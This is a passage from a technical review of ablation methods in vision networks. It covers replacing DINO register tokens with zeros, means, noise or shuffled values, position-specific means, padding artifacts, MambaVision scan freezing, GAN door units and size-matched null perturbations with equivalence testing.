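The mean keeps only what is constant in a register. Noise adds variation of the right size but loses the relationships between coordinates. Shuffling, a form of resample replacement, keeps those relationships because the values come from real images. Parodi and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of shuffling depends on which images share a batch. If many of them belonged to the same class, information about the class could survive the shuffle, a problem the mean does not have.

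Comparing zero with the mean is especially informative because both are constants, so by Li and Janson's reasoning, any extra damage from zeros must come from the value itself.

Registers set to zero also remain in the computation. Like batch normalisation, layer normalisation ends by adding a learned shift β, so it turns a vector of zeros into β. All four zeroed registers therefore enter the next attention block as the same vector, and they still receive attention and contribute to other tokens.

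The researchers used the networks' outputs for four tasks, without retraining the networks. For classification, they trained a linear classifier on the class tokens of 40,000 ImageNet images and tested it on another 10,000. For retrieval, they matched two altered views of the same picture among 2,000 pictures. For correspondence, they matched patches between two such views, allowing an error of one patch. For segmentation, a linear classifier assigned each patch to one of 21 categories. The segmentation score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over categories.

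### Results at two sizes

The table gives the ViT-S results for DINOv2 with registers and for DINOv3. Patch similarity is the average cosine similarity between a patch token in the edited network and the same token in the intact one. A value of 1 means the two tokens point in the same direction.

| Network and measure | Intact | Zero | Mean | Noise | Shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, classification (%) | 67.3 | 48.4 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 67.8 |
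| DINOv2, correspondence (%) | 69.1 | 64.3 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| DINOv2, segmentation (%) | 71.3 | 61.7 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 71.2 |
| DINOv2, patch similarity | 1.000 | 0.605 | 0.959 | 0.955 | 0.952 |
| DINOv3, classification (%) | 62.0 | 25.4 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| DINOv3, correspondence (%) | 78.9 | 57.8 | 78.8 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| DINOv3, segmentation (%) | 78.5 | 47.6 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| DINOv3, patch similarity | 1.000 | 0.584 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

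Replacing the register tokens with zeros lowered DINOv3's classification accuracy by 36.6 points and its segmentation score by 30.9 points. None of the other replacements changed any score by more than 0.6 points. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of an accuracy near 62% is about 0.5 points, so differences this small may be due to chance.

The larger networks behaved the same way. In the ViT-B version of DINOv3, replacing the registers with zeros lowered classification from 73.3% to 36.8% and segmentation from 83.4% to 59.6%. In both ViT-B networks with registers, the other three replacements changed the scores by at most 0.8 points.

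These results support only the conclusion that small and base DINO networks do not need image-specific information in their registers for classification, correspondence or segmentation with frozen features. The conclusion does not cover retrieval, because Parodi and colleagues report no mean, noise or shuffle results for it. Retrieval would also have been a weak test, because even setting the registers to zero lowered it by only 0.6 points in DINOv2.

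The researchers do not state whether they trained new linear classifiers for each condition or reused those trained on the intact networks, which affects how to interpret the damage from zeros. If they reused the classifiers, part of the drop might only mean that the features had shifted from those the classifiers were trained on. If they trained new ones, the drop would mean that a linear classifier could no longer recover the information. The results for the other replacements are less ambiguous because the classifiers still worked, which would be stronger evidence if they had been trained only on the intact networks.

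### How much each replacement changed

Parodi and colleagues used patch similarity to check that their replacements changed something inside the network, because an edit that changed nothing there could not lower its accuracy. Two vectors of equal length with cosine similarity c differ by √(2(1 − c)) times that length. A similarity of 0.959 therefore corresponds to a change of 29%, 0.999 to 4.5%, and 0.584 to 91%.

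By this measure, the check succeeds for DINOv2, whose patch tokens changed by roughly 30% and still supported segmentation as well as before. DINOv3's patch tokens hardly changed, so its segmentation score could hardly have fallen. The small change suggests that DINOv3's patch tokens depend little on the image-specific content of its registers, but it also means that the similarity and the segmentation score are not independent evidence.

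Cosine similarity can also miss changes when a few coordinates are very large. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, compared one register of the giant DINOv2 network across pictures and found an average similarity of 0.9989, but a few extreme coordinates dominated the result. Layer normalisation shrinks these coordinates before attention, so smaller ones can still carry information about the picture.

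Parodi and colleagues also measured how far each edit changed the network's attention. For each token, an attention block computes a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with every token's key to obtain weights that add up to 1, then adds up the values:

update = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where aᵢ is the weight on token i and vᵢ is its value. The researchers compared these weights before and after each edit using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. In the last layer of the ViT-S version of DINOv3, it was 0.177 with zeros and 0.001 with means. In DINOv2 with registers it was 0.144 and 0.005. The divergence grew from layer to layer when the registers were zero. The ratio of 177 for DINOv3 is imprecise, since a rounded 0.001 could stand for anything from 0.0005 to 0.0015, but the gap is large in both networks.

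The equation also shows how a register can be useful without carrying information about the picture. If its key and value are constant, it adds a fixed vector to the update and takes weight away from the other tokens. The amount of weight it takes depends on the query, which depends on the picture. Replacing the register with the right constant can preserve this function, but replacing it with zeros changes the key and value and disrupts it. The success of replacing registers with their mean therefore does not show that they are useless.

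Parodi and colleagues attribute the damage to zeros being out of distribution. Their measurements are consistent with this, but zeroing was also a much larger disturbance than the other edits. They did not include a size-matched null, which would move the registers equally far in an unrelated direction.

A classifier could read class information from individual registers, which the researchers at first took as a sign that different registers had specialised roles. They changed their interpretation after the replacement results, because the network evidently did not depend on this information. Hayne and colleagues had found a similar gap in convolutional networks between the information a probe can read and the information the network depends on.

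### Zeroing four random patches

As a negative control, the researchers zeroed four randomly chosen patch tokens instead of the four registers, with five random selections per network. Classification performance fell by 1.0 points in the ViT-S version of DINOv2 with registers and by 0.5 in DINOv3. The largest fall was 2.3 points, in the ViT-B version of DINOv3, so zeroing four arbitrary patch tokens does not produce drops of 19 or 37 points.

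This control matches the number of registers but not their influence. In the last layer of the ViT-S networks, the class token gives 17.9% of its attention to the registers in DINOv2 and 29.1% in DINOv3. DINOv2 divides an image into 256 patches and DINOv3 into 196, so four average patches receive at most about 1.3% of that attention in DINOv2 and 1.4% in DINOv3. To match the registers' share, the control would have to zero at least 56 average patches in DINOv2 and 81 in DINOv3. Neighbouring patches are also often similar, so the network can lose four without losing much information.

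Random patches are thus a weak comparison, for the same reason as random units. The patches that receive the most attention would be a fairer comparison. Parodi and colleagues report the random-patch control only for classification, so it does not help interpret the damage to segmentation.

### Replacing the class token with its mean

A positive control applies the same edit to a component known to matter, to check that the method can detect its importance. When Parodi and colleagues replaced the class token with its mean, classification accuracy fell to 0.1%. They concluded that the class token holds image-specific information and that only the registers can be replaced without a comparable loss.

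The class token does hold such information, since the classifier identifies pictures from it, but the 0.1% follows from the design of the experiment. The researchers overwrote the class token after every layer, including the last, which is where the classifier reads it. The classifier therefore received the same vector for every picture and always gave the same answer. With 1,000 equally common classes, one fixed answer is correct for 0.1% of pictures.

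The result would have been the same in a network where no other token used the class token, so it doesn't show whether mean replacement can detect a dependence inside the network. The registers had no equivalent test, because no classifier took them as input and overwriting them after the last layer had no effect on the scores.

A more informative test would replace the class token with its mean and measure segmentation, which uses only the patches. The researchers ran this test with zeros instead of the mean. In the ViT-S version of DINOv2 without registers, zeroing the class token lowered the segmentation score from 70.8% to 33.7% and the correspondence score from 72.0% to 56.1%. With registers, it lowered each score by less than 1 point. They concluded that registers keep the patches from depending on the class token.

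That conclusion relies on replacing tokens with zeros, which proved misleading for registers. In a network without registers, the class token might supply the constant contribution that registers otherwise provide. Replacing it with its mean might then preserve segmentation as well as mean replacement did for registers. If segmentation still collapsed, the experiment would be a real positive control and would also support the claim about protection.

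### Untrained registers and random-unit controls

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, added a register to networks trained without one. They worked mainly with DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, a network trained to match images with text. They first searched the MLP blocks for units that were highly active where outlier patches later appeared, and selected ten such units in the ViT-B/16 version of OpenCLIP. They then appended a token of zeros to the input, copied each selected unit's highest activation to that token and set the unit to zero at every other position.

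The high norms moved from the patches to the new token. OpenCLIP's zero-shot ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3%. DINOv2's score for locating objects rose from 32.2 to 53.8 on one dataset, close to the 56.2 of a version trained with registers.

To check that the choice of units mattered, Jiang and colleagues tried to move outliers in OpenCLIP with random units, drawing the same number from each layer. They copied each random unit's highest activation to a chosen patch, but the patch did not gain a high norm. Random units might have been too weakly active, so the researchers repeated the test with the highest activation of the corresponding register unit, but the patch's norm stayed low.

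The second test matches the units for number, layer and activation, but not for outgoing weights. The register units that Jiang and colleagues examined have unusually large weights into a few coordinates. They argue that these units create outliers by writing large values into particular coordinates, so the difference in weights is part of their proposed mechanism, though it would be a confound in many other experiments. Using random units with equally large outgoing weights into other coordinates would test whether the direction of the weights matters as well as their size.

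Setting the register units to zero everywhere, without moving their activations, lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. Jiang and colleagues report no random-unit baseline for this drop, but they ran a more informative control. They averaged the key and value of their added register over 1,000 images and gave each attention head these constants in place of the token. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, so the drop came from losing a constant contribution, not information about individual images. This agrees with Parodi and colleagues' finding for trained registers.

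The success of an untrained register is weaker evidence on this point, because the register can still collect information as it passes through the network. Parodi and colleagues cite that success as a hint that register content may not matter. In DINOv2, a linear classifier that Jiang and colleagues trained on their untrained added token reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.1% for a trained register and 85.6% for the class token.

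### Larger networks and tasks that read the registers

Parodi and colleagues tested only small and base networks, where registers may play a smaller role. Darcet and colleagues found outlier patches in DINOv2 only at the large size and above, so the smaller networks had no outliers for registers to replace. This size threshold does not apply to every training method, since *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* reports high-norm tokens in a small network trained with labels.

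Lappe and Giese found a related difference in DINOv2 networks with registers. In the last layer, the class token placed most of its attention on patches in the small and base networks, but more on registers in the large and giant ones. They also restricted the last attention block to one type of token at a time. The output based on patches alone closely matched the intact output in the small and base networks, while the output based on registers alone matched it better in the giant network.

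Yet the giant network kept its accuracy of 87.0% in the 2024 experiment, which fixed every register at its mean in every layer. The two findings are compatible if the giant network normally passes information to the class token through its registers but does not need them for classification. Lappe and Giese edited only the last layer, after the registers had already collected information from the patches. When the registers are fixed in every layer, the class token may collect more of that information directly from the patches.

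Register content does matter when a task uses it directly. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained a decoder to reconstruct pictures from the patch and register tokens of a frozen DINOv2 network. Keeping the decoder and patches fixed, they changed the registers and compared each reconstruction with the original picture using DISTS, a score for structure and texture where lower is better. The score was 0.1044 with the picture's own registers, 0.1121 with registers predicted from its patches, 0.1289 with mean registers and 0.1333 with predicted registers shuffled between pictures.

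This experiment comes closer to a positive control than replacing the class token did. It shows that replacing registers with means or shuffled values can reveal a dependence on their content. The dependence is partial, since the decoder also had all the patches. The information in the registers concerned appearance more than objects. Adding registers to the average patch token raised the share of variance explained in a picture's average colour from 0.735 to 0.820. Such information may be of little use for naming the object.

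Drexlin and colleagues replaced registers only in the decoder's input, while Parodi and colleagues replaced them inside the network. The decoder had also learned to use registers during training. A DINO network might similarly learn during fine-tuning to use register content it did not need before, and Parodi and colleagues do not rule this out.

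## Where in the image an edit acts

A channel has a value at every location in its feature map, unlike a register token, which has no location in the image. An edit to the channel normally overwrites all of these values. For example, a truck's wheels may occupy only two or three of the 196 locations in a 14 by 14 map, but zeroing the wheel channel changes the map wherever the channel is active, whether or not a wheel is there. Researchers can instead use a different replacement value at each location, or edit only a few locations.

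### One mean or a mean for each location

Suppose that a wheel channel has a 4 by 4 map. At the 12 border locations it outputs 2.5 on every picture, for reasons unrelated to wheels. At the four inner locations it outputs 5 where there is a wheel and 0 elsewhere, and each inner location contains a wheel in 10% of pictures. A picture with one wheel might produce this map:

```
2.5  2.5  2.5  2.5
2.5  0    5    2.5
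2.5  0    0    2.5
2.5  2.5  2.5  2.5
```

The mean for each location is 2.5 at the 12 border locations and 0.5 at the 4 inside, so the mean for the whole channel is (12 × 2.5 + 4 × 0.5)/16 = 2.0. The last two columns show the sum of the squared changes over all 16 locations.

| Replacement value | Border | Inside | Change, one wheel | Change, no wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 100 | 75 |
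| One mean for the channel | 2.0 | 2.0 | 24 | 19 |
| A mean for each location | 2.5 | 0.5 | 21 | 1 |

A picture without wheels has no wheel evidence to remove. Using the whole-channel mean still changes its map almost as much as the map with a wheel, because the edit erases the fixed difference between the border and the inside. Averaged over all pictures, the squared change is 21 with one mean for the whole channel and 9 with a separate mean for each location. The difference of 12 comes entirely from erasing that fixed pattern. If later layers use the pattern, accuracy can fall even if they don't use the channel's response to wheels.

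A mean computed separately for each location keeps whatever is typical of that location, including patterns caused by how photographers frame their pictures. If wheels usually appear near the bottom of the reference photographs, the averaged map for a unit that responds to wheels is higher there.

In the networks Morcos and colleagues tested, replacing activations with their means did more damage than replacing them with zeros. They averaged each element of the map separately, which kept any fixed pattern in the map, so the loss of such a pattern cannot explain the difference.

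### Padding at the border

A filter at the edge of an image extends beyond it, and convolutional networks often fill the missing positions with zeros, which is called zero padding. A filter that subtracts the average of a pixel's eight neighbours from the pixel itself outputs 0 on a plain grey area with a brightness of 8. Along the edge, three of the eight neighbours are padding, so the average falls to 5 and the output rises to 3.

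Such patterns can look like a property of the network's units. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) describes a convolutional model of biological neurons in which one group of sampled activations seemed to respond strongly to every stimulus. The group disappeared when the researchers sampled only the central regions of the feature maps. They still kept the border in their main analysis, because padding artifacts are part of the network's normal operation. The same reasoning favours a mean for each location, which leaves the artifacts in place for later layers.

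Later layers may also have adapted to the border. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) compares padding methods in a network that increases image resolution. Zero padding estimated the missing values exceptionally poorly, but the network learned to reduce its errors near the edge to about the same level with every method. An edit that erases the border pattern could disrupt this compensation and cause new errors.

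Information about position can survive even when a network averages each feature map into a single number. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, trained a convolutional network whose final step was this averaging to identify which cell of a grid contained a small picture. It was always right on grids of up to 7 by 7 cells. The result was the same with three kinds of padding, so zero padding was not the only possible source of the information.

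They then studied a network that labels every pixel in street scenes. They ranked its channels by how much their average activation changed when a scene was flipped horizontally. Zeroing the top 500 of 2,048 channels lowered the segmentation score from 74.0% to 64.7%, while zeroing 500 random channels lowered it to 70.5%. The ranking used absolute differences in activation, which tend to be larger for very active channels, so part of the gap may be due to the size of the edit.

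This objection applies less to a comparison between the two sides of the scene. Islam and colleagues also ranked channels by how much more active they were when pedestrians were on the left, and made a separate ranking for the right. Zeroing ten "left" channels lowered the score for the left half of the scenes by 0.6 points, while zeroing ten "right" channels lowered it by 0.08. Results for the right half were consistent with this. Both edits covered the whole map, so the difference must come from the channels, not from where the edit acted.

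### Position signals in vision transformers

A vision transformer usually receives position information directly, and some of it remains in the output. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) trained linear models to predict a patch's position from its output vector. They used microscope images of uniform materials, which have no real gradient, such as sky above ground, that could reveal position. In a small DINOv2 network, the predictions explained at least about 80% of the variance in position. The activations of some single units rose almost steadily across the image regardless of what it showed.

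A single mean over all images and tokens would flatten such a ramp, and researchers could mistake the resulting damage for the effect of losing image content.

The problem depends on the network and the depth. Pawlowsky and colleagues found much less position information in CLIP and in DeiT, which learns from labelled images. Single units became less positional with depth in DINOv2, which adds position vectors at the start, but more positional in DINOv3, which applies a position signal in every attention layer. *AutoRASOR* (2026) reports the same trend for DINOv3 on 45 microscope images, where patches near the edge resembled other edge patches more in later layers.

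Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026), in *INSID3*, removed position information on purpose. They wanted to match objects between pictures, but DINOv3 patches on the left of one picture tended to match patches on the left of another, even if the two showed different things. They ran a picture of random noise through the network and found the directions along which its patch vectors varied most. With these directions as the columns of a matrix B, they changed the patch vectors F of real pictures to

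F′ = F − FBBᵀ

This edit raised the share of correct matches by up to 6.6 percentage points on a test of finding corresponding points in two pictures. Cuttano and colleagues kept the original vectors for grouping patches within a picture, because position helps with that task. The same edit can therefore improve one task and harm another. Noise also has no typical composition, so it can help researchers separate position patterns produced by the network from those that reflect how people frame photographs.

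### Freezing the MambaVision scan

Kousar and Zia compared a single average with an average for each token position in MambaVision. Some of this network's blocks use attention, while others, called Mamba mixers, pass information along the token sequence in a scan. For one channel, the scan reads token t, updates a memory h and produces an output y:

hₜ = exp(ΔₜA)hₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here x is the input and A is a learned constant. The step size Δ controls how quickly old information fades and how strongly the new token enters the memory. B determines what the scan writes to memory, and C determines what it reads out. The network calculates Δ, B and C from the image, so they normally differ between images and between tokens.

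The researchers froze these parameters at reference values from 256 images. In "mean mode" they averaged over images and tokens, and in "position mode" over images only, which kept a fixed profile across positions. They froze all six Mamba mixers of the smallest model and measured the loss of accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet images, in percentage points:

| Frozen parameters | Mean mode | Position mode | Difference |
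|---|---|---|---|
| Δ, B and C | 1.14 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Δ only | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| B only | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| C only | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The difference between the modes estimates how much the fixed profile contributes. For the step size, keeping the profile avoided about 72% of the loss, and the 95% intervals do not overlap (0.39 to 0.69 in mean mode, 0.03 to 0.27 with the profile kept). For B and C, the profile made almost no difference, so nearly all of their small effect came from dependence on the image. A researcher who froze the step size only in mean mode might attribute the loss of half a point of accuracy to removing its response to the image, when most of that loss came from removing a profile that was the same for every image.

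Replacing the outputs of all six Mamba mixers with their means caused a 3.90-point drop, so the image-dependent part of the scan parameters accounts for about 20% of what the mixers contribute. In the two larger models, the shares were 32% and 28%.

To check that freezing can reveal a strong dependence on the input, Kousar and Zia applied it to a Mamba language model that had to copy random sequences. Freezing B or C in either mode reduced copying accuracy from 19% to zero. Freezing the step size in position mode preserved nearly half of the benefit of having seen the sequence before, while freezing it in mean mode preserved less than a tenth. But every sequence began to repeat at the same token position, so a fixed profile may have been unusually useful in this test.

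Mean mode is also the larger edit, because it removes variation between positions as well as between images. A size-matched null would show how much of the 0.39 points depends on the profile. It is also unclear how much of the profile comes from scan order and how much from how people compose photographs. Recalculating the profile on noise or shifted photographs would help separate the two.

### Switching on door units in an image generator

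Restricting an edit to one location lets researchers test how its effect depends on what is already there. Bau, Zhu and colleagues did this in *GAN Dissection* (2018) with networks that turn random numbers into pictures. The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues, which also contains the ski-resort experiment, repeated the test on a larger scale with a network that generates church exteriors. The researchers edited a layer with 512 units, each with an 8 by 8 map. Each location on the map corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels in the final picture, although later filters spread its influence further.

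They first selected the 20 units whose strongest activations overlapped most with trees and set them to zero everywhere in the image. Across 10,000 images, this removed 53.3% of the tree pixels. Buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. This is good evidence that the units help produce trees. The intact buildings are weaker evidence that the units affect only trees, because tree units are probably almost inactive on buildings, so zeroing them there would change little.

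Bau and colleagues forced 20 door units to values that each unit normally exceeds at only 1% of locations. They made this edit at every location of 10,000 pictures, for a total of 640,000 edits, and used a segmentation network to count the new door pixels. Doors were easy to add to buildings, especially over an existing window, but almost impossible to add in trees or the sky. The new doors varied in size and style to suit the building.

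Every edit forced the same units to the same values, so the locations where it failed serve as controls for those where it succeeded. The size of the edit is unlikely to explain the difference. Door units are probably less active in the sky than near a window, so forcing them to the same values probably changed them at least as much in the sky.

Alternatively, the segmentation network may have failed to recognise doors in such odd places. In the 2018 study, Bau and colleagues followed the effect of a similar edit through the later layers without relying on segmentation. The final feature layer changed more when they edited a location near a building than when they edited one near trees or sky. The generator therefore seems to suppress the door signal where a door would not fit.

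Choosing the wrong 20 units is also an unlikely explanation. When the researchers searched for door units in the 2018 study, they excluded locations that had no door and where none appeared even with all the units set to their average values for doors. They describe most of the sky, grass and trees as places where doors will not appear.

Context also affected removal. In generated conference rooms, zeroing 20 units per object erased most people, curtains and windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. The researchers suggested that the generator had learned to treat chairs as essential to a conference room.

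Neither study reports switching on random units at the locations where doors appeared. *GAN Dissection* includes a random-unit baseline for a different edit, zeroing 20 units that caused visible flaws. That edit reduced a measure of distance from real photographs from 43.16 to 27.14, while zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17. The baseline shows that removing 20 arbitrary units does not improve the pictures, but not whether forcing other units to high values over a window could also produce a door. Switching on 20 tree or dome units there, with changes of the same size, would test this.

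### Controls for location

If an edit to a classifier writes zeros, repeating it where the feature is absent can be a misleading control. In the 4 by 4 map above, zeroing the wheel's location changes one value by 5, while zeroing an empty inner location changes nothing. The wheel's location would seem more important only because it held a nonzero value. A fairer control adds to the empty location a perturbation with the same norm as the original edit, in a direction unrelated to the wheel channel's outgoing weights.

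The control region also needs to match the edited region in area and distance from the border. If an edit covers four patches on a truck, the control should cover four patches in the same arrangement elsewhere in the image. Random placement may not be enough because, in the small map, 12 of the 15 locations without the wheel are on the border, so a random control would usually test the border pattern.

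Flipping the images horizontally shows whether an edit lowers accuracy because of the feature it removes or because of where it acts. Suppose a channel responds to wheels, and zeroing the left half of its map lowers accuracy by 8 points on images with wheels on the left. If the drop comes from removing the wheel signal, it should nearly disappear after the flip, and zeroing the right half should now cause it. If the network is sensitive to edits in the left half whatever the image shows there, zeroing that half should still lower accuracy by about 8 points.

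Shifting an image can change a network's prediction even when the network hasn't been edited. Islam and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet gave the same answer for only 89.5% of images after random shifts of up to 8 pixels. Researchers therefore have to compare the edited and intact networks on both the original and shifted images. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) describes a suitable test set in which the same object appears in the central cell of a grid or in an outer one, with the same size and background.

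Flipping is easier than shifting, but it has two drawbacks. Filters can be asymmetric, so flipping a picture may change a channel's activation for reasons other than position. Islam and colleagues checked for this by flipping the filters as well, and still found that removing the position channels did more damage than removing random ones. Flipping also leaves every object at the same distance from the centre. Pawlowsky and colleagues note that earlier attempts to remove position bias by averaging over flips and rotations left patterns that were symmetric about the centre. Testing whether an edit does more damage near the border than in the middle therefore requires shifted pictures.

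## Perturbations of equal size as a baseline for removing whole blocks

Kousar and Zia used perturbations of equal size as a baseline to measure how much of the damage from removing a block comes merely from shifting the residual stream that far at that point. They worked mainly with MambaVision, whose scan they froze in the experiment described earlier. They removed its mixers, the parts of the blocks that move information between tokens, and left the MLPs in place. MambaVision-T, the smallest model, has six Mamba mixers and six attention mixers. All of them are in the last two of its four stages, and the Mamba mixers come first within each stage. The larger models, MambaVision-S and MambaVision-B, have 12 and 15 mixers.

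For comparison, the researchers removed the attention modules from two networks without Mamba mixers, DeiT-Small and Swin-T. DeiT-Small works at one resolution throughout, while Swin-T lowers the resolution from stage to stage, as MambaVision does. They tested every network on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

### Shuffling the change that ablation makes

Kousar and Zia removed mixers by mean replacement. If a mixer's output for one token is x and its mean over reference images and tokens is x̄, replacing x with x̄ adds this perturbation to the residual stream:

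Δ = x̄ − x

Suppose a mixer has four channels, its output is (1, 2, 3, 1) and its mean is (4, 2, 2, 1). Replacing the output with the mean adds Δ = (3, 0, −1, 0). To make a size-matched null, the researchers left the mixer's output in place and added the entries of Δ in a different order, for example (0, −1, 0, 3), which gives (1, 1, 3, 4). Both added vectors have a norm of √(3² + 1²) = √10, so both edits move the residual stream equally far at the same point, but the null moves it in a direction unrelated to what the mixer computed.

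Each mixer has its own random order, which stays the same for every image and token. The researchers averaged the damage over ten orders because a single order might, by chance, put large values into sensitive channels.

As a check, they also made a sign-flip null, which keeps the size of the change in each channel but reverses about half of the signs at random. For example, a change of (3, 0, −1, 0) might become (3, 0, 1, 0). This null is weaker because it changes the unreversed channels exactly as the real ablation does, erasing what the mixer computed there. In a reversed channel it adds x − x̄ instead of x̄ − x, which exaggerates what the mixer computed by doubling the output's distance from its mean. In the example, the third channel's output goes from 3 to 4, although its mean is 2.

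Finally, they replaced each mixer's output with its output on another image. This resampling gives realistic values, but the perturbation is about √2 times as large as with mean replacement, so it cannot serve as a size-matched null. In MambaVision-T, the ranking of mixers by damage was almost the same under both methods (Spearman's correlation 0.96). Resampling did significantly more damage than mean replacement in seven of the 12 mixers and significantly less in none, as one would expect if damage depends mainly on the size and location of the perturbation.

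### Content effect and content share

When Kousar and Zia removed the second attention layer of DeiT-Small, accuracy fell by 9.66 percentage points. The null, a perturbation of equal size, lowered it by 5.44 points. Subtracting the null damage from the real damage gives a content effect C of 4.22 points. C is negative when the null does more damage than the real ablation.

Because x̄ is a single average over images and tokens, part of a content effect can come from losing a fixed pattern across positions.

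A block that costs 0.1 points when removed is unlikely to have a content effect of 1 point. To compare networks whose blocks do different amounts of damage, Kousar and Zia calculated a content share:

R = √(Σ max(C² − v, 0) / Σ d²)

The sums run over all the blocks in a network, d is the damage from the real ablation, and v is the sampling variance of C. Subtracting v corrects for noise, which makes C² larger on average. A content share of 0 means the nulls reproduce the damage of every block, and 1 means the content effects are as large as the damage. Suppose two blocks do 4 and 3 points of damage and have content effects of 2 and −1.5. Without the noise correction, R is √(6.25/25), or 0.5. Squaring removes the minus sign, so the content share also rises when a null does more damage than the real ablation.

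### Showing that two kinds of damage are about equal

The average content effect over the 12 mixers of MambaVision-T was −0.016 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.049 to +0.024. The interval includes zero, so the difference between real and null damage is not statistically significant, but this does not show that the two are equal. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a test can miss a meaningful difference when the data are too few or too variable. With 2,000 images instead of 50,000, the interval would have been about five times as wide, and the test would probably have missed a true difference of 0.1 points.

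A standard test assumes that there is no difference, but an equivalence test assumes that the true difference lies outside a margin that researchers choose as negligible. Kousar and Zia chose 0.10 points. The researchers then test whether the data rule out a content effect of −0.10 or lower, and separately whether they rule out one of +0.10 or higher. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, they can call the two kinds of damage equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin, since a 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end. For MambaVision-T, the interval runs from −0.044 to +0.016, well inside ±0.10.

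The conclusion depends on the margin, which *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends setting in advance, based on the smallest effect that would matter. Kousar and Zia set theirs after a pilot with one shuffled order per mixer and before the runs with ten. They justified it by the variation among nulls. In MambaVision-T, the damage from a single mixer's null had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.08 points across the ten orders, so a content effect below 0.10 points would be smaller than the typical gap between the least and most damaging orders.

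That margin is reasonable for one mixer but generous for an average over 12, which varies much less. It is also large for a network in which removing a block does little damage. In MambaVision-B, removing a mixer does 0.11 points of damage on average, so a content effect almost as large as that could count as negligible.

MambaVision-B also shows that a difference can be both statistically significant and equivalent to zero within the margin. Its average content effect was +0.037 points, with a 90% interval from +0.016 to +0.058. Tomek and colleagues say this happens when a large sample allows a very small effect to be measured precisely.

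### Real and null damage for single blocks

All the figures in this table except the content share are in percentage points:

| Network | Average damage per block | Average content effect | Largest effect, real ablation worse | Largest effect, null worse | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
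| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | +0.04 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +0.07 | 1.01 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | −0.11 | 4.22 | 8.75 | 0.91 |

The results for Swin-T and DeiT-Small show that the damage from the nulls does not always match the damage from ablation. After correction for multiple tests, eight of Swin-T's 12 blocks and seven of DeiT-Small's 12 layers had significant content effects. Each MambaVision model had only one or two.

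Averages can hide these effects because positive and negative ones cancel. DeiT-Small's average is only −0.11 points, although its layers range from −8.75 to +4.22. The equivalence result for MambaVision-T therefore applies to the average across its mixers, not to each mixer. For one of its attention mixers, the 95% interval runs from −0.161 to +0.089, which is too wide to establish equivalence. The last attention mixer has a clear content effect. Removing it caused a loss of 0.23 points, while the equal-sized perturbation caused a loss of only 0.04, so most of the small loss from removal depended on what the mixer computed.

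Removing the first attention mixer of the third stage caused a drop of 1.13 points, the largest for any mixer. Its null, a perturbation of equal size, caused a drop of 1.29 points, so the mixer's top ablation rank is no evidence that what it computes is especially important.

Kousar and Zia concluded that, relative to damage, MambaVision's content effects on accuracy are about as large as Swin-T's and much smaller than DeiT-Small's. Each comparison depends heavily on the first block of the other network. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the null lowered accuracy by 10.1 points and the real ablation by 1.4, and the formula counts the square of this difference as content. Recalculated from the published results without this layer, DeiT-Small's content share falls from 0.91 to about 0.46. In Swin-T, the first block accounts for 70% of the squared damage, and without it the share rises from 0.24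 to about 0.43. Both shares would then be close to MambaVision-S's 0.42. The small damage per block in MambaVision is a firmer finding than any ranking by content share.

### Accuracy, confidence and the rank of the correct class

Kousar and Zia's three measures sometimes conflicted. Removing the last attention mixer of MambaVision-T lowered accuracy more than its null did, but lowered the log-probability of the correct class less. A network that has become more confident in general can assign more probability to the correct class on average and still rank it first less often.

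The researchers used the rank of the correct class among all 1,000 scores to separate confidence from the order of the classes. Multiplying every score by the same positive number changes the probabilities but not the ranks. By this measure, the average difference between real and null damage in MambaVision-T was 2% of the average real damage. The log-probability differences, which reached about 0.1 nats, were therefore mostly changes in confidence. In Swin-T, 11 of 12 blocks had significant content effects on rank, so removing them changed the order of the classes more than the perturbation's size alone would explain.

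### Which points in the network are fragile

To compare sensitivity at different points, Kousar and Zia divided the norm of each perturbation by the norm of the residual stream. This ratio was about 0.19 for two mixers in the third stage of MambaVision-T. Removing the Mamba mixer lowered accuracy by 0.08 points, and removing the attention mixer lowered it by 0.58, about seven times as much. Null perturbations of equal size lowered accuracy by 0.11 and 0.62 points, almost the same difference, so the difference does not depend on what the two mixers computed.

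Among the six attention mixers, null damage rose almost linearly with relative size, by 5.4 points per unit, so an increase from 0.2 to 0.3 added about half a point. The six Mamba mixers all received perturbations with relative sizes between 0.19 and 0.23, and removing each mixer caused a loss of between 0.08 and 0.28 points.

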